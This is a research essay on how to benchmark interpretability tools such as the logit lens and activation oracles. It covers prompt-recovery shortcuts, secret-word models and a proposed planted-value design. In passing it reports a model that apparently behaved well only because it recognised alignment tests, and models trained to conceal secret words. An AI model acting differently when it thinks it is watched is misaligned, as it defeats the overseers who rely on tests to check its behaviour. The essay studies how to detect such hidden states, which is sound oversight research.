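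Even a tool that can't recall anything may depend on someone who can. Brauer and colleagues studied questions such as "What is the atomic number of tungsten plus the atomic number of carbon?", with dots or other filler between the question and the answer. They applied the logit lens at the filler tokens, combined the results into a list of 50 tokens, and gave the list to Claude Sonnet 4.6, which had to name the numbers that the target model was working with. Sonnet did not receive the question. These are the shares of cases in which both numbers were found:

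| Method | DeepSeek V3 (%) | Kimi K2 (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Top two numbers in the list, no judge | 35.2 | 74.1 |
| Sonnet, full list | 82.3 | 90.0 |
| Sonnet, numbers only | 36.4 | 73.1 |
| Sonnet, full list with the two correct numbers replaced at random | 39.2 | 28.2 |

Brauer and colleagues conclude from the sharp drop in the last row that Sonnet selects numbers from the list instead of generating them. That is true in most cases, but Sonnet still named both numbers more than a quarter of the time when neither was in the list. It probably recognised the names of elements in the list and supplied their atomic numbers. Denamganaï mentions another benchmark, WorkspaceBench, where a language model also turns the logit lens's tokens into concepts and the lens does much better against other tools. Without a control like the one in the last row, it is hard to tell how much of such an improvement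 comes from the language model's own knowledge.

Another task in *Reading Between the Dots* uses systems of equations with nonsense variable names and random numbers, so a judge without the question has no knowledge to recall. The correct intermediate was among the top two numbers in 82.1% of DeepSeek V3's cases, and Sonnet raised this only to 82.6%. The researchers also copied what the model had stored at the filler positions from one problem into another. The answer to the first problem then rose, on average, from 236th to 15th in the model's ranking of possible outputs, which is good evidence that the model uses what it stores there. This is a convincing test for the logit lens, but a verbalizer that recovered the equations from the activations could still solve them itself.

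We therefore need to know the intermediate value to score what a tool reports about the middle of a calculation, but a matching report doesn't show that the tool read the value there. As with the maths problems, the target model's mistakes only partly help. If the model wrongly recalls that Tesla died at 85 and answers "astatine", a verbalizer that outputs 85 may have read that number from the activation, or it may have recovered the word "astatine" and inferred 85 from the element's atomic number.

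## What the tests share, and how to build one that prompt recovery cannot pass

Nobody can read the meaning of an activation directly, so all of these tests take their answer keys from somewhere else. The source of the key largely determines how a tool can score well without reading the target model.

| Where the known answer comes from | Example | Shortcut that stays open |
|---|---|---|
| The text, or general knowledge about it | Alice's country | Recover the prompt and answer as any reader would |
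| Planted by fine-tuning | A secret word | Guess a common word, or use a verbalizer that learned the same fact |
| Built into the network | The fraction of letters that are "x" | Recover the input and run the algorithm |
| Inferred from the question | Tesla's age at death | Recover the question and work out the step |
| The activation's own numbers | How well a description rebuilds them | Write false text that helps the reconstructor |
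| The model's later behaviour | Whether it will soon stop reasoning | Find clues in the text so far |
| Injected by researchers | A vector for pirates | Notice a disturbance, or report a change every time |

Random networks are not in the table because they supply a comparison and not an answer.

Benchmarks from the second half of 2026 still use answer keys that a verbalizer can match by recovering the prompt. *Faithful Activation Verbalization* (2026) compares verbalizers on texts of up to 64 tokens and grades existing verbalizers' answers against the source text. This is a sensible measure of text recovery, but it can't measure anything else. In *Verbalizing Multi-Token Concepts in LLMs* (2026), the answer key is the concept a model needs to fill in a blank, so a verbalizer that recovers the sentence can work out the concept too.

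Planted answers avoid this problem because the text does not contain them, but lucky guesses can still inflate the scores. *Verbalizing Activation Differences with Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) counted how often a verbalizer mentioned one model's secret word when describing a different model. This was rare for most words, but with models based on Qwen2.5-7B, "book" appeared in 40% of the outputs about models with a different secret. The verbalizer's high score on the model whose secret was "book" is therefore weak evidence that it detected the secret.

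### AObench

AObench, which Bauer and colleagues released in June 2026 along with better activation oracles, combines several kinds of answer key. One of its 11 tasks uses the secret-word models. In others, the oracle has to say whether the target is being sycophantic, lacks a piece of information or is about to backtrack. In another, the oracle has to predict which answer the target would give to a multiple-choice question if it had to stop reasoning and answer immediately. Language models judge how specific the oracle's descriptions are and whether they are obviously wrong.

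Bauer and colleagues tried to make the tasks robust to text inversion, with mixed success. In one task, an oracle has to give the numbers in an equation from its activations, and in another it has to identify the subject of a text. Recovering the text would be enough to pass both. They also include PersonaQA, but describe it as questions about the system prompt in use, which an oracle might recover as well.

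The task they consider most promising resembles the earlier test with neutral phrases. It gives the oracle activations from identical tokens in different contexts and checks whether its answers differ meaningfully. An oracle can still pass by recovering the preceding text or, in principle, by giving two different wrong answers.

The overall score is adjusted for chance, so guessing should score about 0. The original training recipe scored 0.244 and the improved one 0.435. New training questions gave the largest single gain, raising the score to 0.310 on their own. Replacing web pages with text written by the target model raised it to 0.274 on its own. Using activations from five neighbouring layers added about 0.05, although Bauer and colleagues report in the abstract of the conference version that using several layers gave no substantial gain.

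It is hard to tell how much of the improvement comes from reading activations better, because an oracle could also gain points by recovering text more accurately or following instructions better. The score for avoiding hallucinations rose from 68.8% to 84.6%, but it averages four tasks, including the ones on numbers and subject matter, so it doesn't mean that 84.6% of the oracle's claims are true.

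The graders also introduce error. Bauer and colleagues warn that language models are noisy judges of open-ended answers and recommend reading the oracle's outputs by hand. When they tried to use such judges to train the oracle, they had trouble getting the judges to tell good answers from bad ones, even with a detailed rubric.

### Questions about what the model will write next

The new training questions are meant to be hard to answer by text inversion. Claude Sonnet 4.6 takes a chain of thought written by the target model, splits it in two, and writes a question about the second part. The oracle gets activations from the first part only. Sonnet is told to choose questions that are hard to answer from the text of the first part but could plausibly be answered using the activations from that part. If the target is halfway through a geometry problem, for example, the question might be which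 theorem it will try next.

This is a better question than one about the details of a system prompt, because the answer depends on what the target model is about to do. But Sonnet can only guess whether a question meets both conditions. The target may not have chosen a theorem by the cut, and then the activations don't contain the answer and the training rewards guessing. Or the choice may be obvious to a good mathematician who reads the first part. Since the oracle starts as a copy of the target, it could also recover the first part and continue the reasoning much as the target did.

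The target's output is also partly random. If the target would try similar triangles in six runs out of ten and the Pythagorean theorem in four, the answer key records whichever one it wrote. An oracle that correctly predicts that similar triangles is the more likely method will be marked wrong 40% of the time.

### Keeping only the answers that agree

An oracle's answers to the same question vary, and Bauer and colleagues use this variation to filter out hallucinations. In consensus sampling, they draw 10 answers and keep the most common one only if enough of them agree. On the secret-word task, a single answer was right 46.6% of the time. When they required at least 80% agreement, accuracy rose to 94.3%, but only 19.4% of the items passed.

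In 1,000 items, that means keeping 194 answers, of which about 183 are right. Taking a single answer per item would give about 466 right answers, so the filter loses roughly 280 correct answers while removing nearly all the wrong ones. This suits an auditor who can follow up only a few leads, but not a monitor that has to catch every case.

Agreement shows that an answer is repeatable. Filtering by agreement works here because the oracle's wrong answers vary more than its right ones, which may not be true elsewhere. The oracle that answered "the number 10" for every sum would have passed the filter each time. An oracle that recovers the prompt and reliably draws the same conclusion from it would also pass.

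Torrielli and colleagues tested whether the level of agreement can serve as a probability. With 20 samples at the standard temperature (the setting that controls how random the answers are), agreement differed from accuracy by an average of 6 percentage points for the Qwen3-8B oracle and 18 for the Gemma 2 9B one. Adjusting the temperature helped, and five secret words with known answers were enough to choose a good setting. Asking the oracle how confident it was did not help, and the Gemma 2 9B oracle wrote "100" almost every time.

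They also point out that the secret-word task limits how well any tool can do by guessing. Without the activations, the oracle's input would be the same for all 20 secret words, so it could be right for only one of them. Few other tasks have such a limit.

### Rerunning the model to get an answer

When the answer depends on what a model will do, researchers can reduce the problem of random output by running the model many times. In *Test your best methods on our hard CoT interp tasks* (March 2026), Ivanova, Tyagi and colleagues released nine tasks on chains of thought, most with labels of this kind. They wanted solvable tasks with reliable answers and no obvious shortcuts, which a language model couldn't already solve by reading the reasoning.

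One task is to predict whether Qwen3-32B will stop reasoning within the next 100 tokens. To label each case, the researchers ran Qwen 50 times from the same point. They labelled it "yes" if at least 45 runs stopped between 20 and 60 tokens later, and "no" if at least 45 were still reasoning after 200. They dropped cases that met neither condition. Long reasoning chains are more likely to be near their end, so the researchers balanced the two labels among chains of similar length.

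GPT-5.2, reading the chain of thought, did worse than chance on this task when its examples and settings came from other subjects. It predicted that Qwen was about to stop in at least 93% of cases. Probes on Qwen's activations, trained on other subjects, reached an AUC above 0.90. But a simple classifier based only on word frequencies in the chain of thought also beat GPT-5.2 by a wide margin, so GPT-5.2 had missed a pattern in the text. The probes' advantage over GPT-5.2 is therefore not strong evidence that activations contain something the text doesn't.

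A task can therefore be too hard for one text-only method and still not require activations. Across the seven main tasks, the word-frequency classifier was among the best methods on unfamiliar subjects. *When Reading the Chain of Thought Falls Short*, the conference paper on the nine tasks, reports that no method is best on all of them and that human reviewers often do no better than chance. The oracles that Bauer and colleagues trained on these tasks could match linear probes but never clearly beat them.

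A tool can also match correct labels by detecting something else. For the sycophancy task, Ivanova and colleagues compared Qwen's answers with and without a stated user preference, so they knew on which moral dilemmas the preference changed its answer. But Qwen changes its answer more readily when it is uncertain. A baseline that measured only Qwen's uncertainty at each sentence reached an AUC of 0.83 on a new subject, about as good as the best methods, so a tool that seems to detect deference to the user may only be detecting uncertainty.

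### Injecting a concept

Researchers can also create the answer themselves by adding a vector to the model's activations, so they know what they changed, at which layer and how strongly. Jakkli and colleagues did this when they steered Qwen towards pirates. In much of the other work of this kind, researchers test whether models can report changes to their own activations, and the same controls would also suit tests of external tools.

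Ferrara (2026), in *Open-Weight Masked Introspection*, altered activations in eight open models and asked each model whether anything had changed. In some runs nothing had changed, so a model that always answered "yes" would score no better than chance. Other runs used a random change meant to disturb the model's output about as much as the real one, to check whether the model could identify the change or had only noticed some damage. Ferrara achieved a close match for only one model. A separate copy of the model received only the visible text, to measure how much an outsider could infer.

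The models' answers were no better than guesses, with an AUROC of about 0.5007 over 11,216 pairs of trials. Two checks make this negative result informative. A linear probe on the same activations detected the change with 95.8% accuracy in one model and 75% in another, so the activations contained information about it. A model that Ferrara had trained to report such changes got all 200 of its test trials right, so it is possible to pass the test. Few negative results on verbalizers include both checks.

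One model, Qwen2.5-7B, gave the same yes-or-no answer every time, but its reported confidence separated real changes from shams with an AUROC of 0.647. The choice of score can therefore hide a signal, as in the dispute over accuracy and AUC for activation oracles.

A positive result can be just as misleading. *Residual Streams Read, Recurrent States Remember* (2026) describes a trial in which the researchers injected the concept "lightning" and asked the model what it detected. "Lightning" became the most likely next word, up from about 19,000th place in one model and 25,000th in another. But the researchers had written the beginning of the model's answer, including "Yes, I detect an injected thought". The model only had to supply a noun, and the injected vector may simply have made "lightning" more likely. The paper acknowledges that the trial does not show spontaneous detection.

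This is a serious objection for introspection. *A mechanistic study of language model introspection* (2026) requires a model's report to come from a representation of its own state, and excludes a direct translation of that state into words. The user of an external tool wants a direct translation, so the objection doesn't apply to a verbalizer that detects "lightning". The problem with testing verbalizers on injected concepts is that the model did not compute them. The "lightning" vector was eight times as strong as an average activation, so a tool that detects it may still miss a faint intermediate result that the model computes while doing a sum.

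### A worked design

The following design is an illustration, not a published experiment. It combines a planted fact with a calculation, so the answer is private to the model and the model has to compute it.

Researchers make two fine-tuned copies of an ordinary model. Model A learns that ZOR, a made-up name for a number, is 7, and Model B learns that it is 4. The tool's developers have trained it only on the original model, so it has learned neither value. Both copies then receive the question "Is ZOR × 6 + 5 more than 20?" and must answer immediately. The tool receives activations from one copy and must report the number that copy reached before adding 5.

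| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Value of ZOR | 7 | 4 |
| ZOR × 6 | 42 | 24 |
| ZOR × 6 + 5 | 47 | 29 |
| More than 20? | yes | yes |
| More than 35? | yes | no |

Both models receive the same prompt and output "yes". A tool that recovers only the prompt and the output, even perfectly, has the same information in both cases. If it reports 42 for Model A, it will also report 42 for Model B, where the correct answer is 24.

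In the closest published experiment, Torrielli and colleagues gave the same prompts to models that were concealing "moon", "ship" and "snow". The answer there was a word that the model represented almost all the time. The model needs the result of ZOR × 6 only briefly, and such a result is closer to what users of these tools want to know about.

#### Does the model compute 42?

Model A may not do the multiplication. The question is equivalent to asking whether ZOR is more than 2.5, so the model could compare 7 with 2.5 and answer "yes" without representing 42. In that case, a tool that did not report 42 would be correct.

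The researchers should first check that the model can use the planted value to answer a yes-or-no question, since models trained on planted biographies often couldn't. One way is to vary the last number in the question. Model A should answer "yes" to "more than 46?" and "no" to "more than 47?".

The next check is an interchange intervention, which researchers also use on networks with known algorithms. When asked "Is ZOR × 6 + 5 more than 35?", Model A answers "yes" and Model B answers "no". The researchers copy an activation from Model A into Model B, at the layer and word where the tool will read. If Model B uses the information in that activation, its answer should change to "yes". Copying in the other direction should change Model A's answer to "no".

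This question ends in 35 and the original one in 20, but the difference doesn't affect the test. Both begin "Is ZOR × 6 + 5 more than", and a transformer's activations at those words cannot depend on a number that comes later. A swap at the word "than" therefore tests the same activation that the tool reads in the original question. If the swap has no effect, the model isn't using anything at that position, and the researchers should look elsewhere before they conclude that the tool failed.

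A successful swap still leaves some doubt, because the activation may carry 7 or 47 instead of 42. The researchers can separate these by copying it into a different calculation. Suppose they ask Model B whether ZOR × 3 + 1 is more than some number, and insert the activation from Model A's original question:

| What Model B takes from the activation | Total | More than 30? | More than 45? |
|---|---|---|---|
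| nothing | 4 × 3 + 1 = 13 | no | no |
| the value of ZOR | 7 × 3 + 1 = 22 | no | no |
| the product | 42 + 1 = 43 | yes | no |
| the final total | 47 | yes | yes |

Only the product gives "yes" and then "no". Real models will be messier, since one activation can carry several of these numbers and the two copies may store them slightly differently.

#### Scoring complete pairs

Two models are enough for a whole benchmark, because each can learn values for 100 made-up names. Each name gives a pair of items, one from each model. Suppose a text-only tool gives Model A's correct answer for both items in every pair, as it does when it always answers 42 for ZOR. It gets half of the 200 items right, which may look good for a question with so many possible answers, but it never gets both items in a pair right.

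Now suppose that another tool gets both items right in 45 pairs, one in 50 pairs and neither in 5. Then:

item accuracy = (2 × 45 + 50) / 200 = 70%

pair accuracy = 45 / 100 = 45%

The 70% score overstates how much the tool reads from the activations, since a tool that ignores them can get 50%. The 50 pairs with one right answer are no evidence that it read anything, because giving the same answer for both models would produce them too. The 45 pairs with both answers right require the tool's output to change with the model, and to the right number.

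Random guessing can also complete pairs. A tool that picks 42 or 24 at random each time will complete a quarter of them. If ZOR can be any whole number from 3 to 12, there are 10 possible products, and independent guesses will complete only one pair in 100. All of these values give "yes" to the original question, so the output still doesn't reveal which one was used. With 100 pairs, the margin of error on a score of 45% is about 10 percentage points.

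#### Reading 7 and multiplying

A verbalizer cannot pass this test through prompt recovery alone, but it can pass by combining reading with inference. It might find 7 in Model A's activations, recover "× 6" from the prompt, and do the multiplication itself. Passing would still establish that it had read something private to the model, which most benchmarks cannot show. But its claim that the model reached 42 would be a guess, because it did not read 42 in the activations.

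To rule this out, the researchers would have to edit the activation before the tool reads it, changing the encoded product from 42 to 24 and leaving the 7 alone. A tool that reads the product should then output 24, while one that multiplies should still output 42. This depends on finding the part of the activation that encodes the product. Existing methods often failed to control even the carried 1 in Llama's addition, so the edit may fail for reasons unrelated to the tool. An easier check is to run the logit lens on the same activations. The logit lens can't multiply, so if it ranks 42 highly for Model A and 24 highly for Model B, the activations probably contain the products.

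### Rules for a benchmark

The ZOR design suggests some rules that would apply to other subjects too.

1. **Change the model and keep the prompt and output the same.** Even the correctness of the output can give the answer away. In one of their tasks, Ivanova and colleagues tell Qwen that a Stanford professor favours a certain answer, and a tool has to detect whether this influenced it. When the professor was wrong, language models that read the reasoning reached an AUROC above 0.96, largely by checking whether Qwen's answer was correct. The researchers therefore made the professor always right.

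2. **Keep the answers out of the tool.** A verbalizer that starts as a copy of Model A has learned that ZOR is 7. If developers tune the tool on some of the made-up names, they should test it on others.

3. **Check that the model uses the value where the tool reads it.** Researchers should do this, and drop the names that fail, before they run the tool. Otherwise they may be tempted to drop the ones it got wrong.

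4. **Score complete pairs, with many possible answers.** The "book" result is a reminder that possible is not enough. The answers should also be about equally common, or a tool can do well by naming its favourite.

5. **Run the tool where there is nothing to find.** The original model has never learned a value for ZOR, so a tool that reports 42 from its activations is making it up. Activations from the wrong source can also expose a flaw in the questions. Denamganaï had a language model choose between true and false accounts of a conversation while reading the transcript of a different one. It should have scored 0.50, but it scored 0.60, so something in the wording of the accounts was giving the true ones away.

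6. **Ask for something that needs no judge.** A number is either right or wrong. If the tool has to choose between two options, researchers should ask in both orders. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) asks an oracle whether the model believes it is "in evaluation or in deployment", then reverses the two words and averages the results, so that a preference for the last option cancels out.

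These rules are much easier to follow for arithmetic than for the questions that safety researchers care about most. For example, nobody knows how to give one copy of a model a suspicion that another copy lacks while keeping their outputs identical, or how to verify that the first copy has the suspicion.

### Judging tools by what they are good for

Google DeepMind's *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* argues that researchers should instead show that interpretability is useful on what it calls proxy tasks. These are objective tasks that can be done on today's models and that track progress towards a larger safety goal. One example is predicting which change to a prompt will stop an unwanted behaviour.

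The team came to this view partly through its work on sparse autoencoders, which took up much of 2024. At first it tried to make them reconstruct activations more accurately. Nanda (2025) says in *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability* that he learned little from the first half of that year. The team learned more when it began to ask what the autoencoders could do. They were good at suggesting hypotheses that nobody had thought of, but linear probes and steering vectors worked better when researchers already knew which concept they wanted to detect or change.

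The team's main example of success is a test of Claude Sonnet 4.5, which had shown no misaligned behaviour in Anthropic's alignment tests, apparently because it recognised them as tests. When Anthropic's researchers subtracted a steering vector computed from two contrasting prompts, the rate of misaligned behaviour rose to about 8%. They did not need a full account of how Claude represents being tested, and sparse autoencoders did no better than this simple vector.

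This is a strong case against optimising a score that has no clear connection to any use. Reconstruction scores for natural language autoencoders have the same weakness, and a ZOR score could end up with it too, because a tool that gets 95% on made-up numbers might be no help in an audit.

But a shortcut can pass a usefulness test as easily as any other test. Google DeepMind gives the example of a lie detector that catches only explicit admissions, such as "I should lie now". It would do very well on a benchmark full of such admissions but miss strategic deception, and so would a verbalizer that works by text inversion. The team recommends repeatedly checking whether the task still tracks the real goal, and trying simple methods, such as reading the chain of thought, before complicated ones. Trying simple methods first amounts to requiring a text-only baseline. The team also recommends tests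 in which researchers train a hidden goal into a model and others try to find it. These tests have planted answers, as the ZOR design does.

The two approaches therefore overlap a good deal. They differ when a tool is useful but may not be reading the model, and then it matters whether users can check its output. When a verbalizer's odd remarks about Russian led Anthropic's researchers to faulty training data, they could inspect the data, so it mattered little how the verbalizer had produced the remarks. The Sonnet 4.5 result is harder to check. Google DeepMind acknowledges that it is difficult to tell whether such an intervention removes the model's awareness of being tested or changes its behaviour through some side effect. If a monitor's only output is that a model privately suspects a test, users have nothing to check that output against, so they need separate evidence that the monitor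 can detect things the transcript doesn't reveal.
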